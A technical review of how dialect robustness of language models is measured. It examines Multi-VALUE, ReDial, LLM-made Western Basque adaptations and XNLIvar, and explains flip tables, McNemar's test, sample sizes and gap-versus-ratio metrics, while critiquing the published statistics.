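Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to convert about 35,000 questions into six varieties of English. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU (57 subjects from accounting to religion). Only the questions changed, while the answer options and any supporting text stayed in standard English. They tested three models: Mistral 7B (2023), Gemma 2B and GPT-4o mini (both 2024). The losses on BoolQ were moderate:

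| Variety of the question | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 71.3% | 85.4% | 87.7% |
| Chicano English | 72.0% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| African American English | 67.7% | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Indian English | 68.1% | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| Singaporean English | 66.5% | 79.8% | 84.6% |

On SciQ, no model lost more than 2.6 points in any variety.

Pan and colleagues also report a reduction in accuracy of up to 20%, but only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so the starting score is 100% and can only fall. This figure can be misleading. On MMLU questions in Singaporean English, Gemma 2B got 21.6% of its previously correct answers wrong, yet its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties because it correctly answered about as many questions that it had previously missed. MMLU questions have four options, so 34.1% is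 not far above guessing, and a model that guesses often will change many of its answers after any rewording.

The ordinary accuracy figures have a problem too. Pan and colleagues scored each dialect only on the questions that the rules had altered, but compared that score with standard-English accuracy on nearly all the questions. GPT-4o mini appears to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, its largest drop in any variety. But the rules for Chicano English altered only 6,772 questions, and of those the model had answered correctly in standard English, it still got 95.2% right, the highest share for any variety. So its standard-English accuracy on the altered questions was at most 68.7%, compared with 71.5% on the full set. At least 2.8 of the 6.1 points therefore come from comparing different questions.

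Rules are better suited to studying one feature at a time, which is almost impossible with human rewriting. Pan and colleagues found that dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, while moving a prepositional phrase to the front of the sentence lowered it in all three models. They then examined three rules more closely: "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a problem with the car"), a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all". On the questions where one of these applied, that single rule produced at least 45% of the loss caused by the full dialect, and between 64% and 85% in the American dialects. These percentages again exclude questions the model first answered incorrectly.

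Multi-VALUE's output differs somewhat from what a speaker would write. eWAVE describes spontaneous speech, and people may not use all its features in a typed exam question. Multi-VALUE also uses uncommon features more often than speakers do, to stress-test models. It changes grammar but leaves most of the vocabulary and spelling alone, whereas the Basque and Spanish adapters changed both a great deal.

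For ReDial, Lin and colleagues instead hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven English benchmarks in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the programming problems. Under the guidelines, all the speakers had to leave numbers, units, names and code unchanged, but they could add or remove small words, including fillers, to make the text sound natural. The annotation platform blocked copying and pasting to discourage the use of AI tools.

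A second AAVE speaker then read each rewrite and edited anything that sounded unnatural. People who didn't speak AAVE checked that each rewrite kept the essential information, and GPT-4o classified it three times as a valid or invalid paraphrase. If GPT-4o rejected it all three times, a person rechecked the problem. Lin and colleagues sent faulty rewrites back to the speakers until everything passed. Tran and colleagues don't report this step for VialectBench.

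In tests that Lin and colleagues ran in late 2024, the average score across all the models with plain prompts was 59.7% in standard English and 52.9% in AAVE, a gap of 6.8 points. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 2.6 points lower in AAVE, and GPT-4o scored 11.6 points lower.

GPT-4o's score on the planning problems fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, which accounts for about four-fifths of its total drop, while its logic score hardly changed. With a prompt to think step by step, its planning drop shrank to 10 points. Most of the original drop therefore can't be due to an inability to understand AAVE.

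Some of the drop in scores may come from the instructions, which the speakers also rewrote. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark, not an instruction to use that name. A function with the wrong name would presumably fail the automatic tests even if its logic were right. The rewrites can also add helpful information. In one programming problem, only the AAVE version explains why the example returns "False".

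For comparison, Lin and colleagues applied Multi-VALUE's rules to the standard problems. Of the five models they tested this way, only Phi-3 Mini (2024) had a larger drop in performance from the rules than from the human rewrites.

Yang rebuilt ReDial in 2026 and found 16 duplicates and several corrupted questions that careful checking had missed. One question contained the phrase "the nth number in the newman conway python_function" because an automatic replacement had overwritten the word "sequence". Yang's corrected version has 1,200 problems. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 (2026), still did worse on the AAVE half, so these errors did not cause the gap, and it was not limited to the models of 2024.

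### Adaptation by a language model

Most dialects have no equivalent of eWAVE or Multi-VALUE, and paying speakers is slow and expensive. A language model can do the rewriting if its training data included enough of the dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) combines this method with the previous one. It prompts a model to translate 2,850 multiple-choice questions using 13 written rules of African American English, such as leaving out "are" in "We are better than before". Lin and colleagues object to using models as translators because the models may have the biases that the test is supposed to reveal.

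The Basque example is BasPhyCo, the set of 356 five-sentence stories that a model must judge as plausible or implausible. Bengoetxea and colleagues translated the stories from Italian into standard Basque by hand, adapted names and other local details, and avoided words typical of any dialect. Latxa 3.1 70B, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on Basque, then rewrote them in Western Basque. Bengoetxea and colleagues chose Western partly because it is distant from the standard and partly because in early trials models tended to produce Western forms anyway.

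Each plausible story shares most of its sentences with its implausible versions. If Latxa had rewritten a shared sentence in two different ways, the stories would have differed in wording as well as plausibility. The prompt therefore included all the versions of a story, with instructions to list the distinct sentences, adapt each one once, and reassemble the stories. It also included a worked example in which *Mikel lanera joan da* ("Mikel has gone to work") becomes *Mikel lanera jun de*. However, the example doesn't follow the instructions consistently, because "Mikel has answered the messages" ends in the Western *erantzun dauz* in two of the stories but keeps the standard auxiliary, *erantzun ditu*, in the third.

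The prompt also allowed non-standard spelling and called for text as close as possible to spoken language, so the dialect version is more informal than the standard one, as in XNLIvar.

A linguist who is a native speaker inspected the output and found many real Western forms along with some that don't exist:

| Standard | Latxa's version | Meaning | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| itzali | amatatu | to switch off | Western word |
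| galtzak | prakak | trousers | Western word |
| aterkiarekin | aterkixegaz | with the umbrella | Western ending |
| nuen | neban | (auxiliary verb) | Western form |
| mugikorra | mobillora | phone | Invented |
| tomate | totame | tomato | Invented |
| sagar | saga | apple | Invented sound change |

Latxa also made grammatical errors. In *Teknikarixak ez dau oraindiño etorri* ("The technician has not arrived yet"), it added the ending *-k*, which marks the subject of a verb that takes an object, although "arrive" doesn't take one. In another sentence, it combined a plural noun with a singular verb form. Bengoetxea and colleagues say that invented words make up a very small part of the dataset, but they don't give a count.

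An invented word is more harmful than an odd spelling. If the story depends on the tomato, even a Western Basque speaker would have to guess what *totame* means, so a wrong answer is little evidence of how well the model knows the dialect. It's unclear how many of these errors remain, because the paper's conclusion mentions manual post-editing after the automatic adaptation, but the method section describes only an inspection.

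Latxa 3.1 70B is also one of the models that Bengoetxea and colleagues tested on the stories. It may handle its own version of Western Basque, including the mistakes, better than another model would.

In a later study, Bengoetxea and colleagues had Latxa produce a second Western version of the stories, with a prompt that no longer permitted non-standard spelling. Two native speakers of Western Basque, both with degrees in translation, then evaluated the adaptations by comparing sentences from the standard stories and the two Western versions in 540 pairs, 180 for each combination. For each pair, they said which sentence was more Western, or answered "both" or "neither". Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (a measure that corrects for chance, on which 1 is perfect agreement).

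Neither speaker judged any standard sentence to be the more Western one. The adapted version with free spelling seemed slightly more Western than the other adapted version. Some adapted sentences had no dialect features, such as *Koldo esnatu da* ("Koldo has woken up"), and the speakers marked some of these pairs as "neither". They disagreed mostly about sentences with few dialect features. Only one of them regarded *heldu* for "arrive" as a sign of Western Basque.

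So Latxa writes text that Western speakers recognize as Western. But the speakers didn't have to judge whether the sentences were correct or kept the meaning of the originals. A sentence containing *totame* could easily win a comparison because it looks less standard than one containing *tomate*. Both speakers noted errors in the adaptations without being asked, but Bengoetxea and colleagues don't report how many. To check whether the stored answers still hold, speakers would have to read the Western stories in full and decide for themselves which ones are plausible.

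## Measuring the gap on matched pairs

Each dialect item has a standard counterpart, so researchers can learn more by comparing a model's answers pair by pair than by comparing its two overall scores.

### The flip table

Each pair falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model got the standard version right and whether it got the dialect version right:

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect |
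|---|---|---|
| **Right in standard** | *a* | *b* (harmful flips) |
| **Wrong in standard** | *c* (helpful flips) | *d* |

With *N* pairs in total, the standard score is (*a* + *b*)/*N* and the dialect score is (*a* + *c*)/*N*. Subtracting one from the other removes *a*:

*dialect gap = (b − c)/N = b/N − c/N*

So the dialect gap is the share of harmful flips minus the share of helpful flips. It depends only on the difference between the two, and a small gap can hide a lot of flips. Here are two invented models tested on 1,000 pairs:

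| | Both right | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Both wrong | Standard | Dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 750 | 10 | 0 | 240 | 76.0% | 75.0% | 1.0 |
| Model B | 700 | 60 | 50 | 190 | 76.0% | 75.0% | 1.0 |

The scores are identical, but Model B has eleven times as many flips. A dialect speaker using Model B would get wrong answers to 60 questions that the model answers correctly in the standard language. The 50 gains on other questions don't help a speaker who needed one of those 60 answers.

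Cancellation on this scale happens in current models, at least with a different kind of change to the input. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) rose by 0.2 points overall but fell by 15.9 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

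Some answers would flip even if the text stayed the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that a model can answer the same question differently depending on the hardware or on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. This happens even with random sampling switched off, because tiny rounding errors add up. A count of harmful flips therefore needs a baseline, such as the number of helpful flips or the number of flips between two runs on the standard items. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question with and without the added words, estimated how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracted it.

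Studies also differ in whether they report harmful flips as a share of all pairs or only of those the model got right in the standard language. Model B's harmful flips are 6.0% of all pairs but 7.9% of the pairs it got right in the standard language, and only the first figure fits the equation above. The equation also requires every answer to be either right or wrong. Tran and colleagues, who report harmful flips for Vietnamese alongside the scores, give partial credit in one of their question-answering tasks but count flips there by exact match, so the scores and flips for that task don't fit the equation exactly.

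### McNemar's test

Could a gap be a matter of luck? Suppose dialect makes no difference to how often the model is right. Each flip is then as likely to be helpful as harmful, like a coin toss, and among *n* = *b* + *c* flips the number of harmful ones has a mean of *n*/2 and a variance of *n*/4. Squaring the distance from the mean and dividing by the variance gives

*(b − n/2)² / (n/4) = (b − c)² / (b + c)*

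The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced this statistic in 1947. If dialect makes no difference, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.83 about 0.1% of the time, so these are the thresholds for p < .05 and p < .001. Here *p* is the probability of an imbalance at least this large arising by chance.

Model A scores 10²/10 = 10, which is strong evidence of a real loss, while Model B scores 10²/110 = 0.9, which is little evidence of one. The calculation excludes pairs that the model got right in both versions or wrong in both.

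An ordinary comparison of two percentages uses only the totals, so it gives p = .60 for both of these models and can't distinguish them. It also assumes that the two scores come from separate samples of questions. This makes the difference look less certain than it is, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, a model has about 50% accuracy and its answers flip on 10% of the items. Treating the scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

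The formula is only approximate when there are few flips. Researchers can then either calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly or subtract 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. Both methods make the test slightly stricter.

### Is the Basque gap significant?

XLM-RoBERTa large's gap of 3.86 points on XNLIvar is a net loss of about 24 of the 621 items. The two scores, 75.63% and 71.77%, don't correspond to whole numbers of items, but both match an average over three runs. With a net loss of 24, McNemar's statistic is 576/(*b* + *c*), which exceeds 3.84 only if fewer than 150 items flipped. Because *b* − *c* is 24, *b* + *c* must be even, so the most flips that would still pass the threshold is 148, with 86 harmful and 62 helpful.

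Bengoetxea and colleagues don't report the number of flips. At the 8% rate that Verma and colleagues found for RoBERTa on English paraphrases, there would be about 50. Even 100 flips would give a statistic of 5.76 and p = .016. I expect the Basque loss to pass the test, though probably by a smaller margin than these figures suggest, because the 621 items come from only 207 premises. If an adapter rewrites a premise badly, all three of its items can flip together, but McNemar's test treats them as independent.

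One remedy is to resample the data many times and see how much the gap varies. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) does this for medical exam questions in several languages, keeping all versions of a question together in each draw. For XNLIvar, each premise would be drawn together with its three hypotheses.

Bengoetxea and colleagues make a much stronger claim. They report p < .001 from a chi-square test of independence for both languages and both kinds of model. The scores allow a check on how many flips each comparison could contain and still reach that level in McNemar's test:

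| Model and language | Standard | Dialect | Net loss (items) | Most flips for p < .05 | Most flips for p < .001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa large, Basque | 75.63% | 71.77% | 24 | 148 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Basque | 68.28% | 60.39% | 49 | Any number | 221 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large, Spanish | 74.61% | 73.00% | 10 | 26 | Impossible |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Spanish | 77.29% | 77.13% | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

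Gemma 2's loss is significant at the 5% level however many items flipped, and p < .001 is plausible. But Llama 3.1's two Spanish scores differ by a single item, 480 correct answers against 479, so no test of a difference can give p < .001. XLM-RoBERTa's Spanish loss can't reach that level either, even if all ten flips were from correct to incorrect.

An unpaired chi-square test, which treats the standard and dialect scores as separate samples, doesn't explain the claim either. It gives p = .12 and p = .004 for the two Basque comparisons, and p = .52 and p = .95 for the Spanish ones.

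A test of independence applied to the flip table would give p < .001 nearly every time. It tests whether the model is more likely to get an item right in dialect if it got the standard version right, and it is, because the two versions mean the same thing. Suppose Llama 3.1 had 31 harmful and 30 helpful flips in Spanish, with 449 items right in both versions and 111 wrong in both. The chi-square statistic for independence would be about 323, far above the 10.83 needed for p < .001, while McNemar's would be 1/61, or 0.016. The independence statistic is highest when there are no flips, so a model unaffected by dialect would get the most significant result.

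This explanation is an inference, because Bengoetxea and colleagues don't report the table they tested or the value of the statistic. The description on HiTZ's download page mentions code, but all the folders it lists hold data. If the inference is right, the reported p-values show only that the model's answers to the two versions are related, and they are not evidence of a dialect gap in either language. The scores themselves give decent support for the Basque gaps but not for the Spanish ones, and the Llama 3.1 gap in Spanish is the smallest nonzero gap possible on 621 items.

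Publishing a model's answer to every item would settle such questions. The Ukrainian grammar study came close to this by releasing 19 models' scores on each sentence pair, so anyone can recompute its tests without rerunning the models.

### How many items are enough?

When the true gap is close to zero, its variance is simply the flip rate divided by the number of pairs, as Kübler and colleagues show. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 1.96 × √(flip rate/*N*). In percentage points, this comes to:

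| Pairs | 5% of items flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one VialectBench task) | ±4.4 | ±6.2 | ±8.8 |
| 500 (DIALECT-COPA test questions) | ±2.0 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 |
| 621 (XNLIvar, one version per item) | ±1.8 | ±2.5 | ±3.5 |
| 5,010 (the XNLIeu test set) | ±0.6 | ±0.9 | ±1.2 |

With 100 items, a gap of four or five points may be due to chance. GPT-4o (2024) scored 74% on VialectBench's standard NLI items and 69% in the dialect of the provinces from Quảng Bình to Huế, a net loss of five items. If five items went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the exact two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = .0625, and any further changes in both directions would raise it. A net loss must be at least six items to reach the 5% level in this test, whatever the size of the dataset.

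Larger gaps can also fail to reach statistical significance. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on German questions and reports a difference of 14.3 points with p = .39. Those figures fit a set of only 28 questions, where one model got eight right that the other missed and missed four that the other got right.

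Averaging over several models evens out the quirks of each model but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of items. Tran and colleagues tested ten models, all on the same 100 NLI items. If those items happen to contain unusually difficult dialect words, the average will be off too.

Testing many combinations creates the opposite problem. VialectBench has ten models, six dialects and four tasks, which makes 240 comparisons. Even if dialect had no effect, we would expect about 12 of them to show a statistically significant gap on a test whose actual false-positive rate is 5%. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison or by choosing a few comparisons in advance.

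### Gap or ratio?

Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, divide the dialect score by the standard score instead of subtracting. A ratio of 1 means that dialect makes no difference. They argue that absolute gaps depend on how good the model was to begin with, which makes it hard to compare models, tasks or datasets. For example, a five-point loss is proportionally larger for a model that scores 50% than for one that scores 90%.

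The task is translation from 20 Japanese dialects into English, scored with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. On one of the two sentence sets, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) scored 0.280 from standard text and 0.203 from dialect text, a ratio of 0.725.

A weakness of the ratio, as Mizumoto and colleagues point out, is that it also rises when the *standard* score falls. Training on dialect data moved their models' standard scores by up to about 0.02 in either direction. If Llama's standard score fell by 0.02 and its dialect score stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 0.725 to 0.781 without any improvement in dialect translation.

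Their results for LLM-jp-3 7.2B, a Japanese model, show a similar pattern. With text input, it scored 0.303 on standard Japanese and 0.233 on dialect, a dialect-to-standard ratio of 0.769. A version that takes speech as input scored only 0.204 and 0.159, but its ratio was slightly higher, at 0.779. By this measure the speech version is more robust, even though dialect speakers would get better results with text input.

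The absolute gap has the same weakness. It is 0.070 for the text version and 0.045 for the speech version, which makes the weaker system look even better. Neither measure is very useful without the two scores used to calculate it.

For multiple-choice tasks, a plain ratio has the further problem that guessing earns points, so even a model that understands no dialect at all has a ratio well above zero. One way around this is to subtract the chance score first:

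*share of skill kept = (dialect − chance) / (standard − chance)*

On the Basque items, Gemma 2 27B has a plain ratio of 0.88. Subtracting the chance score of 33.3 from both scores lowers the ratio to 0.77, so the model lost almost a quarter of its above-chance score. For XLM-RoBERTa large, the same correction lowers the ratio from 0.95 to 0.91. The corrected ratio is very unstable when the standard score is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

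### Scores near chance

If a model scores at chance in the standard language, its dialect gap doesn't measure how well it handles dialect. Qwen2.5 0.5B (2024) scored exactly 33% on VialectBench's NLI items in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects, so its gap is zero for each dialect. It most likely gave every item the same label. A model that picked labels at random would also have an expected gap of zero, but its answers would flip between right and wrong on about 44% of the items.

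Scores below chance usually mean that something else went wrong, such as answers that don't match any of the permitted labels. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) scored 7.05% on the native Basque items and 14.33% on the full dialect set, but this difference doesn't show that it understood the dialect items better.

The effect of dialect is harder to see when the standard score is only a little above chance, because the score has little room to fall. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) scored 38.81% on native Basque and 33.78% on the dialect set when its prompt contained no solved examples. With one example per label, it scored 56.68% and 48.66%. Without examples, the model lost nearly all of its margin of about 5.5 points over chance on the dialect set. With them, it kept about two-thirds of a much larger margin, so the growth in the gap from 5.0 points to 8.0 is weak evidence that the examples made it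 more sensitive to dialect.

Before interpreting a gap, researchers should check that the standard score is clearly above what guessing could produce. On three-way NLI, a model that guesses at random can score about 43% on 100 items and 37% on 621 without unusual luck. Where the answers are unevenly distributed, as in the Basque stories, the standard score should be clearly above what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer.

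## Inference in Basque and Spanish varieties

Bengoetxea and colleagues tested four main models on XNLIvar in 2025. Two are encoders, XLM-RoBERTa large (2019) and mDeBERTa (2021), and two are generative models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B (both 2024). All four scored lower on Basque dialect than on standard Basque in every set-up and with every prompt. They also scored lower on Spanish dialect than on standard Spanish, but the drop was usually smaller.

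### The encoders

In the table below, "standard" means the native Basque set or its Spanish translation. "Dialect" means the full XNLIvar set, which has 894 Basque and 666 Spanish items. Scores are percentages and gaps are in percentage points.

| Encoder and set-up | Basque standard | Basque dialect | Gap | Spanish standard | Spanish dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, model transfer | 72.09 | 68.24 | 3.85 | 74.02 | 73.07 | 0.95 |
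| XLM-RoBERTa, translate-train | 75.63 | 73.21 | 2.42 | 74.61 | 73.72 | 0.89 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, translate-test | 75.85 | 71.63 | 4.22 | 73.86 | 71.77 | 2.09 |
| mDeBERTa, model transfer | 70.21 | 67.26 | 2.95 | 74.13 | 71.57 | 2.56 |
| mDeBERTa, translate-train | 72.14 | 69.77 | 2.37 | 72.25 | 70.77 | 1.48 |
| mDeBERTa, translate-test | 72.68 | 70.28 | 2.40 | 72.30 | 69.89 | 2.41 |

The extra sentence versions may make the Basque gaps slightly too small. Bengoetxea and colleagues report the gap with one version per item only for XLM-RoBERTa after translate-train, where it is 3.86 points instead of 2.42.

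Both encoders did worst in Basque when they had only English training data. Fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa on machine-translated Basque instead raised its dialect score by 5.0 points, even though the translations are in standard Basque. That gain is larger than the model's drop from standard Basque to dialect in any set-up. Standard-language data can evidently help dialect speakers too when a model is weak in the language overall.

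The scores for translate-train and translate-test are too close to rank the two methods. On standard Basque, XLM-RoBERTa's scores in the two set-ups differ by 0.22 points, or about one item. When Heredia and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on translated Basque three times, changing only the random seed, its scores on the native set had a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

Spanish accuracy drops by less than one point in only two of the six rows, both for XLM-RoBERTa, although Bengoetxea and colleagues write that it does so in most cases. On average, mDeBERTa lost just over 2 points in Spanish and about 2.6 in Basque, so among the encoders, the contrast between the two languages comes mostly from XLM-RoBERTa.

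After translate-train, two encoders trained only on Basque scored lower on the dialect set than on the native set. BERTeus (2020) fell from 68.81% to 63.67%, while RoBERTa-Euscrawl (2022) fell only from 73.43% to 72.24%.

### The generative models and their prompts

Each cell shows the standard score followed by the dialect score, in percent, on the same sets as before.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, Basque | Gemma 2 27B, Basque | Llama 3.1 70B, Spanish | Gemma 2 27B, Spanish |
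|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 38.81 → 33.78 | 64.90 → 57.61 | 62.96 → 59.42 | 71.50 → 70.37 |
| Task and examples | 56.68 → 48.66 | 66.67 → 60.96 | 62.48 → 62.32 | 72.62 → 72.30 |
| Question | 39.61 → 31.54 | 65.70 → 57.49 | 62.16 → 54.27 | 73.91 → 72.79 |
| Question and examples | 58.61 → 50.11 | 68.28 → 61.52 | 70.69 → 69.24 | 73.43 → 72.14 |
| "Chain of thought" | 60.71 → 49.22 | 66.99 → 58.05 | 77.29 → 75.52 | 76.97 → 74.56 |

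With the prompt that gave each model its best score on standard Basque, Gemma scored 6.8 points lower on dialect and Llama scored 11.5 points lower. Llama's drop was about two-fifths of its margin above chance on standard Basque.

Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that Gemma is more robust to dialect than Llama. Gemma scored higher in both varieties of Basque, but its drop from standard Basque to dialect was only slightly smaller, averaging 7.4 points over the five prompts compared with Llama's 8.2. Llama's average loss would probably have been larger if it hadn't scored so close to chance on the two prompts without examples, even in standard Basque.

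Neither generative model scored close to XLM-RoBERTa's 73.21% on Basque dialect, although XLM-RoBERTa has less than a hundredth of Llama's parameters. The comparison is uneven because XLM-RoBERTa was trained on about 392,000 labelled pairs, while the generative models were given at most three examples. In Spanish, for which they presumably had far more training text, both generative models beat XLM-RoBERTa's best dialect score.

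The "labels only" prompt contains an instruction to answer with one of the three labels but doesn't name the task. The next prompt names the task and adds one solved example per label, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of naming the task.

The two question prompts differ only in the examples, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Adding the examples raised Llama's Basque scores by about 19 points in both varieties, and its dialect gap stayed at around 8 points. The examples apparently helped Llama with the task in general but not with dialect in particular. Gemma gained 2.6 points in standard Basque and 4.0 in dialect. In Spanish, the examples cut Llama's dialect gap from 7.9 points, its largest in that language, to 1.5.

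The instructions and solved examples in the prompts were all in English. Standard and dialect items had the same prompts, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But a Basque speaker would usually write the whole request in Basque, and the models might do better or worse on such requests. Bengoetxea and colleagues also didn't try solved examples in dialect, which might narrow the gap.

The "chain of thought" prompt is misnamed, since the term normally means that a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This prompt gives the model the role of an expert linguist, defines NLI, shows the same three examples without reasoning, and requires a one-word answer. Llama's improvement in standard Spanish, from 70.69% with the question and examples to 77.29% with this prompt, must therefore come from the role, the definition or the layout.

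As a result, the experiments do not show whether step-by-step reasoning helps with Basque dialects. It might, since a step-by-step prompt removed most of GPT-4o's drop in performance on planning problems in African American English. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer.

Prompt wording had an even larger effect on the smaller versions of these models. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.19% on standard Basque when the prompt gave only the labels, but 39.94% when it gave the task and examples. This 21-point drop is far larger than any of its dialect gaps. With the last prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher in dialect (46.22%) than in standard Basque (41.83%). With three of the other prompts it scored well below chance in both varieties, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of dialect.

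### Is Western Basque the hardest?

Bengoetxea and colleagues state in their abstract that encoders "particularly struggle with Western Basque", which would fit its position as a peripheral dialect. The scores for each dialect support the claim for one encoder but not for the other.

| Encoder and set-up | Western (240 items) | Central (591) | Navarrese (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, model transfer | 71.25 | 67.17 | 71.43 |
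| XLM-RoBERTa, translate-train | 73.75 | 74.45 | 71.43 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, translate-test | 71.67 | 72.42 | 74.60 |
| mDeBERTa, model transfer | 62.08 | 70.90 | 60.32 |
| mDeBERTa, translate-train | 66.25 | 72.59 | 66.67 |
| mDeBERTa, translate-test | 69.58 | 71.40 | 73.02 |

mDeBERTa scored lower on Western than on Central in all three set-ups, by 8.8, 6.3 and 1.8 points. XLM-RoBERTa with English training scored 4.1 points *higher* on Western, and in the other two set-ups its scores for the two dialects are less than a point apart. Western has the lowest score of the three dialects in only three of the six rows.

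A model's scores on two equally hard sets of 240 and 591 items could easily differ by up to about seven points by chance. Only mDeBERTa's difference of 8.8 points is outside that range, and the true range is wider because the items come in groups of three that share a premise.

These scores probably come from single training runs, which makes them less stable than averages over several runs. Each score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, and in every row the scores combine to give a slightly higher overall score than the one in the main results.

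Bengoetxea and colleagues base their claim mainly on an ablation using the ten sentences that two Western and two Central speakers had all rewritten. This is the fairest comparison of dialects in XNLIvar because the content is the same. They removed either the Western or the Central versions and recalculated the scores of XLM-RoBERTa (translate-train) and Gemma 2 27B (question and examples).

| Test set | Items | XLM-RoBERTa | Gemma 2 27B |
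|---|---|---|---|
| Full Basque set | 894 | 73.21% | 61.52% |
| Without the Western versions | 834 | 73.14% | 60.79% |
| Without the Central versions | 834 | 72.70% | 61.03% |

XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.44 points higher without the Western versions than without the Central ones, a difference of fewer than four of the 834 items. This suggests that the Western versions were harder. The totals imply that the model got about 44.5 of the 60 Western items right (an average over several runs) and about 48 of the 60 Central ones. McNemar's test requires a net difference of at least six items to reach the 5% level, so a difference of four can't be significant at that level.

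Removing the Western versions also slightly lowered XLM-RoBERTa's score compared with the full set, so they were a little easier for it than the average item. The Central versions of the same sentences were easier still. Gemma did slightly better on Western, getting 43 of the 60 Western items right and 41 of the Central ones. mDeBERTa's scores suggest that Western may be harder for some encoders, but ten shared sentences are too few to establish this.

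### Differences between the Spanish varieties

The Spanish scores vary much more. These are from the translate-train set-up, with numbers of items worked out from the published percentages:

| Variety | Items | XLM-RoBERTa | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 150 | 84.67% | 81.33% |
| Uruguay | 39 | 82.05% | 87.18% |
| Cuba | 195 | 79.49% | 73.33% |
| Andalusia | 165 | 70.91% | 69.09% |
| Tenerife | 117 | 61.54% | 53.85% |

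Bengoetxea and colleagues link the higher scores for Ecuador and Uruguay to standard spelling, which the speakers from those countries kept. Spelling may well matter, but it can't easily explain a range of 23 points for XLM-RoBERTa. The model scored 74.61% on the whole standard Spanish set, so if every speaker's share of the sentences had been equally hard to begin with, rewriting one share in Ecuadorian Spanish would have raised accuracy by 10 points.

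It's much more likely that some speakers received easier sentences. The Uruguayan share was also very small, at 13 premises. HiTZ has released the standard source sentences too, so anyone can check how much of the range comes from the rewriting.

It is also unclear why performance usually drops less on Spanish varieties than on Basque ones. Bengoetxea and colleagues point to the large amount of Spanish in the models' training data. They also found that the Spanish rewrites were closer to the standard in edit distance than the Basque ones, so the drop could be smaller because less of the text changed. Comparing Basque and Spanish items with similar amounts of change would help separate the two explanations, although edit distance is only a rough measure of how different two sentences are.

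### Does word overlap explain the loss?

NLI models often treat shared words as a sign of entailment. The hypotheses apparently stayed in standard Basque when the premises were rewritten in dialect, so a word that occurred in both sentences may no longer match. A model that relies on matching words could then miss an entailment, and it might do better if the hypothesis were in dialect too.

Bengoetxea and colleagues measured the edit distance between each premise and its hypothesis to check whether overlap between the two explained the lower accuracy in dialect. The distances were similar in the standard and dialect sets, so the researchers conclude that overlap has little effect and that the linguistic variation itself is probably the main cause.

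The check makes it unlikely that the rewriting greatly changed the length of the premises or moved them much further from the hypotheses. But edit distance counts characters, and a few of them can make a large difference to which words match. The instructions for the Basque speakers included this example, about two dancers who gave a moving performance at the town's pelota court:

| Version | Sentence |
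|---|---|
| Standard | *Bi dantzari horiek dantza hunkigarria eskaini zuten herriko frontoian* |
| Rewritten | *Bi dantsari hoiek dantza emozionantia eskeiñi zuten herriko frontoien* |

Four of the nine words stay the same, and a loanword replaces a fifth, *hunkigarria* ("moving"). The other four change by five characters in total, but none of them would exactly match its standard form. Two different sentences of this length typically differ by dozens of characters, so five more would hardly affect the distance between a premise and its hypothesis.

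Heredia and colleagues used a more suitable measure for the standard Basque sets. It calculates how similar two sentences are by comparing their words, giving more weight to rare ones. Each respelled word would count as a mismatch. But XLM-RoBERTa splits words into smaller pieces, so the best measure for that model would compare those pieces.

Comparing averages can also miss changes in overlap, because decreases for some items could cancel out increases for others. A more direct test would check whether the items that lost the most overlap were the ones the model newly got wrong.

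Accuracy for each label would also help show whether models rely on word overlap, but Bengoetxea and colleagues don't report it for the dialects. A model that relies on overlap should choose "entailment" less often when overlap falls. It would then get more entailments wrong but might get some contradictions right that it had previously missed. These changes could partly cancel out, because contradictions in the native set share about as many words with their premises as entailments do. That is one reason to think, as Bengoetxea and colleagues do, that overlap accounts for little of the total loss.

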